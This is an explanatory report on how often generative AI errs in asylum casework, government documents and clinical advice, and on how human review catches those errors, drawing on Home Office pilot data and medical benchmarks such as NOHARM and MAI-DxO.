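# Error rates and human review of generative AI in high-stakes public decisions

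## What counts as an error, and what counts as human review?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns in its training data. Large language models, which take in text and write text, matter most for public decisions. British asylum officials have tested one that summarises interviews, and armed forces use them to help rank targets. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. Some of this work feeds into high-stakes public decisions, meaning decisions by or for a public body, health service or armed force that can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, legal status or livelihood.

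Governments therefore want to know how often these systems make mistakes and how many of those mistakes a human checker would catch. Answering these questions requires first defining what counts as a mistake, what total the mistakes are measured against, and what the checker does.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the system should always take the most likely token. Above zero, it makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Two caseworkers who submit the same interview can therefore get different summaries. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, so unlikely words appear more often.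 Developers often leave in some randomness because varied samples tend to improve fluency and correctness on reasoning tasks, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. That order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the modified system ran slower.

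*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such variation has almost no effect when the model gives a token a probability near 0 or 1, but a considerable effect when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in models that reason at length before answering, a small early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning and change the accuracy of the result.

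### Why a fluent answer can be false

Language models generate text by picking likely tokens, which does not involve checking facts. A hallucination is output that is wholly or partly fabricated but reads as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

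Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has nothing to separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones, yet text of this kind calls for a date. Kalai and colleagues turn the intuition into a lower bound. Suppose someone uses the model as a sorter, which has to label statements valid or erroneous in an even mix of the two. Then

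$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is the share of statements it mislabels. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible errors, and is tiny where there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones, and when the last two terms are small, its error rate will be at least about twice the rate at which it mislabels statements. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they conclude that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least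 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Post-training, the later stage that refines the model, reduces hallucination and could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to benchmarks, most of which award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore one that abstains when unsure, and developers tune for the score. Hallucinations have still become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

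An official who gives a model a case file is in a somewhat better position than someone who asks it for a birthday, because the file contains the facts. Models can still contradict the text they are given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related bias from earlier experiments, in which models relied on whether a statement had appeared in their training text instead of on the document they were given. This bias could be a particular problem for people with unusual histories.

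### An invented case, from summary to decision

Suppose a woman claims asylum. In a long interview, she says that police detained her in 2021 and again in 2023, that a clinic treated her for burns after the second arrest, and that she has not been home since she fled, though she phones her mother. A language model summarizes the transcript in one page. The summary has both arrests right, but it states that she went back in 2024 to visit her mother, and it leaves out the clinic.

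The visit is an error of commission, in which the output states or recommends something wrong. The missing clinic is an error of omission, in which the output leaves out something the decision needs. A caseworker who doubts the visit can search the transcript for it and strike the line if it isn't there. But nothing in the summary prompts her to look for the clinic, so to find it she has to read the whole transcript, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

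She may refuse the claim on the grounds that people in real danger do not go home for visits, in which case the flawed summary has led to a wrong decision. If she grants it because two arrests are enough, the decision is right despite the flawed summary. She might also have wrongly refused the claim after reading every page herself. The human baseline is the error rate of people who do the same task without the AI system.

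The British Home Office has run a real version of this tool. Its Asylum Case Summarisation pilot used AI to summarise interview transcripts for decision-makers (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed the flawed ones, and those cases went through the usual process. The 9% is therefore a rate of flawed outputs, none of which were used in a decision. Campaigners at Open Rights Group worry about the omissions that do get through, which they say may affect outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable (*Automating the Hostile Environment AI tools in Asylum Policy Paper*, 2026).

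Omissions are easy to undercount, because a system that writes less commits fewer visible errors. Wu and colleagues therefore listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, and physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. They also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It made no errors of commission, but it had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than every model they tested. Among the real systems, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. That share may be somewhat high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But *IatroBench* (2026), which scores the two kinds of harm separately on a different scale, also found more harm from omission than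 from commission in all six models it tested.

### What older software gets wrong

A predictive scoring program could not have invented the trip home, because it takes fixed inputs, such as a claimant's age and payment history, and returns only a number or a category, such as a fraud risk of 0.7. An image recognition system returns a label or an outline, such as "truck" for a shape in a photo. Both can be badly wrong, and a wrong score can ruin someone. But because their possible answers come from a fixed list, their mistakes are false alarms and misses that an auditor can count once the truth is known. A language model's output isn't limited to such a list, so someone has to read it and judge it.

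Arguments about AI in government often fail to distinguish generative tools from older technologies such as risk scores and image recognition. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion on the Home Office's tools that relies on this distinction, because the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not just index what is already there. The Inter-American Development Bank's *How to Build Public Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) warns that generative tools can invent data or leave things out and still produce a result that looks reliable. Most government experience so far comes from the older technologies, and the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* found that governments still lean towards them. A scandal over a risk score, or a good record in image recognition, is therefore weak evidence about how a summariser will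 perform. Some systems combine the two kinds of technology, for instance by having a language model write up what an image detector found, and each part then has its own error rate.

### The same errors, different rates

An error rate is the share of outputs or cases that contain an error, and the choice of denominator can change it greatly. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. They classed either error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Their headline rates were 1.47% for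 hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, but the same labels yield several other figures.

| What is counted | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences, per sentence of the notes | 191 of 12,999 | 1.47% |
| Major hallucinated sentences, per sentence of the notes | 84 of 12,999 | 0.65% |
| Notes with at least one hallucination (ceiling) | 162 of 450 | 36% |
| Omitted sentences, per sentence of the transcripts | 1,712 of 49,590 | 3.45% |
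| Omitted sentences, per note | 1,712 over 450 | 3.8 each |

The 36% is an upper bound. One prompt design produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes, so at most 162 notes contained a hallucination, and the true number may be far lower. Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. The headline rates suggest they were only a little over twice as common, because the hallucination rate is a share of the text in the notes and the omission rate is a share of the text in the much longer transcripts.

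There is no fixed factor for converting the share of claims that are wrong into the share of responses that contain an error. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The two rates can also improve by different amounts. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were about 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because they made more claims. The error rate per response matters more to an official who relies on a whole summary.

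Researchers also choose which cases to include and how serious an error must be to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on conversations in which users had already flagged a factual error, and OpenAI warns that the resulting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues report severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, but they count an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated it agreed. A majority vote would have produced rates at least as high. With so much room for choice, reported rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of study, cites hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. Anyone who quotes an error rate should say what the researchers counted and who judged it.

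### What the system does, and who checks it

How much a mistake matters depends on the system's role. A system may draft text for a person to sign, such as a letter or a clinical note, summarise evidence, or recommend an answer, such as a treatment or a target. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, reports a failure in which a model picked out the relevant details but then made the wrong recommendation because it hallucinated content. A system decides if its output takes effect as the decision, and it acts if it carries out steps itself, such as sending a message or making a payment.

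A tool's role in practice can differ from its official description. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) page. A legal opinion reported by EIN describes the same tool as filtering what the decision-maker sees. These descriptions can both be true. In the invented case, the model did not decide the claim, but it left out the clinic, which made refusal more likely.

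Norris's answer also cites the principle of a "Human in the Loop", which covers arrangements of very different strength. Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person with power to change the result checks each output before anyone uses it. The specialists in the Home Office pilot did this. A caseworker who reads a summary and then decides the claim has reviewed the claim, but may not have compared the summary with the transcript. For a system that takes actions, the equivalent is a person approving each consequential step beforehand. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately treacherous workplace tasks, with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while the newer GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

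Weaker forms of checking take less work. In sampled review, people check only a share of outputs, often after use, which can reveal a pattern of errors but leaves most individual errors in place. In supervision with power to stop, people watch the system as it runs and intervene if something looks wrong. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, pages staff who can halt a model's work. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to move from reviewing every output towards overseeing and auditing, because they think case-by-case checking cannot keep up with the volume. Appeals come last, and they depend on the person affected knowing that something went wrong and being able to contest it, which may be impossible after a targeting decision because that person may have been killed.

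Two rates measure how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate.

### Three policies

Exclusion bars generative AI from a specific role within an institution, either permanently or until it meets stated conditions. For example, a ministry could keep language models out of asylum recommendations but still let them draft routine letters.

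Staged adoption expands the use of an AI system in steps, with human review throughout and a test to pass before each new step. The OECD has long encouraged governments to try new approaches in a controlled, iterative way, and describes starting in low-risk areas as one workable path. Staged adoption adds the explicit test, and a system that fails it stays at its current step.

The third option is to let the system's decisions take effect at once, with nobody checking them first. The agency can still sample decisions afterwards, keep staff on hand to halt the system, and hear appeals.

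## How often does generative AI fail in public administration?

The best-measured case is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. Specialists rejected 9% of its summaries in a 2024 pilot. After the Home Office gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 22% of them on a first assessment. Most of the other known failures in government were found by chance, so they can't be used to estimate how often these systems fail.

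### The 2024 pilot

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office tested a summary tool in two of its decision-making units, over two eight-week periods, to see whether it would speed up the reading without harming decisions. From May to June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. From September to October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own work, recording 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

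Caseworkers with the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. This saving doesn't account for the time specialists spent checking the summaries. Some caseworkers told interviewers that they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. Caseworkers who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

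Specialists checked every summary and removed the flawed 9% before any caseworker saw them. The Home Office's evaluation does not report how many summaries were removed, how many of the faults were incorrect statements and how many were omissions, or how serious the faults were, so a wrong date could count the same as a missing account of torture.

Reviewers then marked a sample of decisions from both groups using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. Similar shares passed in each group, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decision quality.

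This result applies only to caseworkers who receive vetted summaries, since the pilot could not show what happens when they receive flawed ones. Removing the flawed summaries may also have skewed the comparison. If confused or complicated interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the tool's users were left with easier cases, which would make both the time saving and the quality result look better than they should. The pilot was also too small to test whether the tool affected some groups of claimants more than others, though outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly.

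The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure that both ministers and campaigners have repeated. That is probably six people, since only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. The Home Office excluded the second-phase responses because there were only six. Of the users surveyed, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. All the respondents were judging summaries that had already passed the specialists' check.

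The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was small, that it had not chosen the two units to be representative, and that the data were self-reported. It recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

### Live use since April 2026

In April 2026 an MP asked the Home Office about the error rates of its asylum tools. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, gave the pilot's figure of 9%, according to Parallel Parliament. The summariser went live a week later, on 27 April. Norris was also asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his answer, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that existing quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He added that the department was setting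 up continuing evaluation and a way to report errors. He did not mention anyone checking each summary before use. People reviewed every summary in the pilot, but they review only a sample in live use.

The results of that sampling became public through freedom of information requests and a six-month investigation by campaigners at Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review, where reviewers looked at 56 and failed 30. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, quotes the group's conclusion that 22% of the sampled summaries were unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second. The 30 failures at the second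 stage are 15% of all 203 summaries, but 54% of the 56 that reviewers looked at again.

| What is counted | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check, of all summaries sampled | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| Failed the first check, of those with a reported pass or fail | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| Failed the second check, of all summaries sampled | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| Failed the second check, of those that had one | 30 of 56 | 54% |

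The 54% is a poor measure of how often the tool fails in general, because most of those 56 summaries had already failed the first review. The 15% is the most cautious figure, since it counts only summaries that failed a second review. But it could be too low, because the other 147 summaries had no second review, and any error the first reviewer missed in them is not counted.

All the rates measured against the full sample are well above the pilot's 9%, but the pilot and live use applied different tests. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, Illingworth reports, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score. In the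 invented case from the previous section, the summary that omitted the burns clinic could be removed under the pilot's test but could pass the live test if the rest was right and the specialist found it useful.

The live test is more lenient on omissions than the pilot was, yet more summaries fail it. The tool may therefore perform worse in general use than it did in the pilot, but a summary can now also fail for being unhelpful, which the pilot may not have counted. A breakdown of the 45 failures would settle much of this. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the failures often involved factual errors or misrepresentations, but gives no numbers.

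Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. The 203 checks are on record, but the total number of summaries is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed it. Illingworth explains that the department handles about 17,515 cases a month, which makes roughly 70,000 over four months. The tool was live for only the last few days of April, so three months' worth of cases, about 52,500, would be a fairer total and would raise the share to 0.4%. The share would be higher still if many of those cases did not involve a new summary, reaching 1% if there were 20,000 summaries. On any of these assumptions, specialists checked about 1% of summaries or less.

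Caseworkers who notice a bad summary can report it to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found at least 30 bad summaries among 203. As Illingworth points out, people under-report through voluntary channels, so caseworkers may have noticed more errors than they reported. The inbox is therefore a poor way to measure the error rate.

How many of these errors affected a decision depends on whether caseworkers still read the transcript closely. A summary can save time without replacing the transcript, because people read faster when they already know the outline, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them. Illingworth therefore goes too far in arguing that the 23 minutes saved were reading time and so were saved only to the extent that the summary replaced the transcript. Still, cutting the reading time by a third leaves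 room for skimming, and the pilot did not measure how thoroughly anyone read. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the AI's output against the source. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which wants the tools suspended.

The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information, according to the magazine WIRED, as cited in Bot Mutiny. A spokesperson said the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The reply did not include a different error rate. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who may inspect the tools next year, had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of them "were varied".

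There is also a dispute about whether the rollout has made the system faster. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. But WIRED reported that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June. Both the fall in decisions and the shorter queue are weak evidence about the tool's effect. Decisions may have fallen because there were fewer claims left to decide, and the summariser was live for only the last two months of the year in which the queue halved.

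All these error rates come from an ageing model. Open Rights Group identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, while WIRED's report refers to GPT-4. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would have to measure the error rate again with the prompt and the kind of interviews it actually uses.

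### The policy search tool

The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about how dangerous a claimant's country is by finding and summarising the department's country policy notes. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 did not. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case, based on 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. Similar shares of sampled decisions passed the quality check with and without the tool.

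No error rate for this tool is public. The Home Office reported that users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries, and that 79% of its 39 survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately. But a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer, especially if it is fluent and the user has not read the note. The tool gives references, a safeguard that the summariser lacked in its pilot, and the Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full policy note before they rely on it.

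Every asylum caseworker has had the search tool since July 2025. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text the tool generates.

A recent asylum appeal shows what an AI error in public administration could look like. The Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. She said she had fled forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The refusal letter cited a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, The Law Platform's summary of a July 2026 Guardian report, says that an Upper Tribunal judge could find no trace of the note and that the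 Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm it existed. The judge thought the reference bore the hallmarks of AI. The department later produced an unpublished internal note, but it did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for women facing forced marriage or domestic violence.

Nobody has established whether the search tool or any other AI invented the citation, and the Home Office did not address this in its response. Either way, the department issued a refusal that relied on a document that apparently never existed, and nobody noticed until a judge did.

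### How often do people get asylum decisions wrong?

A 15% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human summaries of the same interviews fail. The Home Office's pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with those who did not, but it did not compare AI summaries with human ones.

The available figures on human performance cover whole decisions, and they show poor results. In 2023–24, before the pilots began, only 52% of the asylum decisions sampled in the Home Office's quality checks met its standard. Tribunal judges allowed roughly half of the asylum appeals they decided in 2024.

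Neither figure directly measures how often decisions are wrong. Quality checkers assess how a caseworker handled and explained a claim, so a decision can fail the check and still be right. Appeals cover only the refusals that someone challenges. Suppose caseworkers decide 100 claims and refuse 50, 40 of those refused appeal, and 20 win. Half of the appeals succeed, but judges have overturned only 20% of all decisions. Some of those 20 people may have won on evidence that the caseworker never had. The appeal figures also exclude any mistakes among the 50 claims that caseworkers granted.

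The 52% is also not comparable with the summariser's 15% or 22%, because a flawed summary need not lead to a wrong decision. Caseworkers' own record still matters in judging the tool. Those who make many mistakes unaided have more to gain from a good summary, but the Home Office also relies on them to catch the bad ones.

### Failures without a rate

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes in which AI errors embarrassed governments, some involving invented references in official documents. Lists like this overrepresent invented facts, because outsiders can check those but can't see omissions in confidential case files. No one knows how many official documents contain AI-written text, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the known cases.

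In one of the clearest examples, the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the review in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Both the firm and the department that commissioned the review had let the false references through. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations.

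In the West Midlands, false information from generative AI contributed to a decision. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, acting on police advice, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police material cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. He retired within days. The invented match was one of several faults in the advice, so the ban can't be blamed on Copilot alone. But nobody removed the match before the group made its decision, and the error came to light only when outsiders scrutinised the ban.

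In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about local rules, with no official between it and the public. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reported that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The reporters chose their test questions to probe for problems, so their results do not give an error rate for ordinary use. The city added stronger warnings but kept the chatbot online. Almost two years later, in January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down.

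## How often does generative AI fail in clinical decisions?

Medicine has better measurements than public administration, because researchers can give a model and a doctor the same written case and have specialists mark both answers. In one benchmark of outpatient cases, the best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst system's in 24.6%. The strongest systems score much higher than general physicians on diagnosis. Results from real clinics are more modest. In a Kenyan trial with more than 9,000 patients, an AI checker improved clinicians' notes but did not significantly change how often treatment failed, and the trial was too small to detect rare harm.

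### Specialist advice on written cases

The NOHARM benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, takes its cases from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 of these exchanges and picked 149 candidates. They changed details such as exact ages and lab values to keep patients from being identified. Specialists then had to approve both the case and the recommended advice. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, specialists also chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, producing another 1,000 versions.

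The researchers asked eight language models to suggest good and bad actions for each case, then merged duplicates to reduce the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 options, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option on the nine-point scale described earlier, without seeing one another's ratings. On the options that counted as appropriate or inappropriate, their scores fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

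A mistake is more serious the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Omitting an action rated 9 is a severe error, omitting one rated 8 is moderate, and omitting one rated 7 is mild. Recommending an action rated 1 is severe, recommending one rated 2 is moderate, and recommending one rated 3 is mild. Another language model checks whether each answer covers each option fully, partly or not at all. This grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

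Besides counting the cases with a severe error, Wu and colleagues calculate an overall score. Precision, P, is the weighted share of an answer's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall, R, is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Mild items have a weight of 1, moderate items 8 and severe items 24. Suppose a case has seven actions, and omitting them would be a severe error for one, moderate for two and mild for four. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that includes every action except the severe one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, while an answer that includes only that action has a recall of 24/44, or 55%.

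The range of 2.9% to 24.6% covers 20 language models and four clinical tools. The clinical tools search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on what they find. They had the lowest rates, with no significant difference between them, and scored higher overall than a group of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best model with downloadable weights. Nearly all the systems were better at avoiding bad advice than at including everything important. Every model did worse on the altered versions of the cases, although the right advice was the same.

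In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in it. The answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was that it was reasonable to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, and to stop if she reacted again. Wu and colleagues use this as their example of a weaker response. A doctor in a hurry could still easily accept it, because the monitoring intervals and the warning of a worse reaction make it look competent.

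The benchmark's percentages assume that a clinician follows the advice exactly and adds nothing to it, so a hospital can't treat them as injury rates. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The cases are also puzzling but rarely urgent, so the rates could be higher or lower in routine visits or on hospital wards. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the absolute figures, because most of these problems affect every system similarly.

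Some errors disappear when one model revises another's answer. Combinations of models from different companies scored 2.6 percentage points higher than models that reviewed their own answers. The gain depended on having a strong model go last, and a badly chosen combination could do worse than a single model.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues gave the same cases to 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six patients: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The grader marked their plans the same way as the models' answers. Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models alone.

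The chat transcripts help explain this. Only 72 of the physicians sent the assistant any messages, and those who did averaged fewer than two per case. They often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the assistant's advice alone, so each contained useful recommendations that the other lacked.

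Physicians may have scored lower partly because the test rewards completeness. A model readily includes routine counselling, while a physician has to type it out and may consider it too obvious to mention. However, both were instructed to give comprehensive advice. Physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who didn't, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the assigned conditions, because those who used it may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

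The study's main outcome was the overall score, so it gives no severe-error rate for physicians, which is the figure a health service would most want. The adviser that recommends nothing has a severe-error rate of 37%, which is a useful minimum standard but doesn't represent how a real doctor would perform.

### Diagnosis one step at a time

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it also presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Most medical models receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), but MAI-DxO has to request them. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests and uses the results to decide whether to order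 more. A coordinating program simulates a panel of clinical experts working on the case together and revises the working diagnosis along the way.

Researchers tested Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

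The physicians' result depends heavily on the conditions they worked under. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, 21 physicians solved 20% of the journal cases and the system solved 85.5%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that those physicians had no access to the textbooks or colleagues they would consult in ordinary practice, and that 21 was too few to support broad conclusions. The published study partly addresses these objections. Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but it remained far below the system's.

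Another objection, which 박 cites from the news site TechCrunch, is that the physicians in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The 36% figure therefore describes generalists working alone on unusually obscure illnesses. The 47% figure for emergency cases is the better human baseline for public policy, because ordinary hospitals see such patients every day.

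Another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, used OpenAI's o1 model and included 76 real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. From the patient's records, the model identified a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause of the decline, which proved correct. Real records make this a harder test than edited cases, but the study compared answers and does not show what would have happened to patients if doctors had acted on them. Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

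### How a better average can hide severe errors

A system that scores 83% is wrong on about 52 of 304 cases. Accuracy counts each mistake equally, whether the system confused two mild infections that need the same treatment or missed a heart attack. A doctor who is wrong more often could in principle do less damage if her mistakes were mostly harmless.

Doctors and the system may also fail on different patients. If the accuracy rates from the Microsoft study applied to 100 emergency patients, doctors would misdiagnose 53 and the system would misdiagnose 20. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the doctors', it would correctly diagnose about 42 of the 53 patients the doctors got wrong. Replacing the doctors would greatly improve average accuracy, but the system would misdiagnose about 9 of the 47 patients the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. That number could be smaller if the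 system mostly fails on cases that doctors also get wrong. It is unlikely to be zero, because Wu and colleagues found that physicians and GPT-5.4 made complementary errors.

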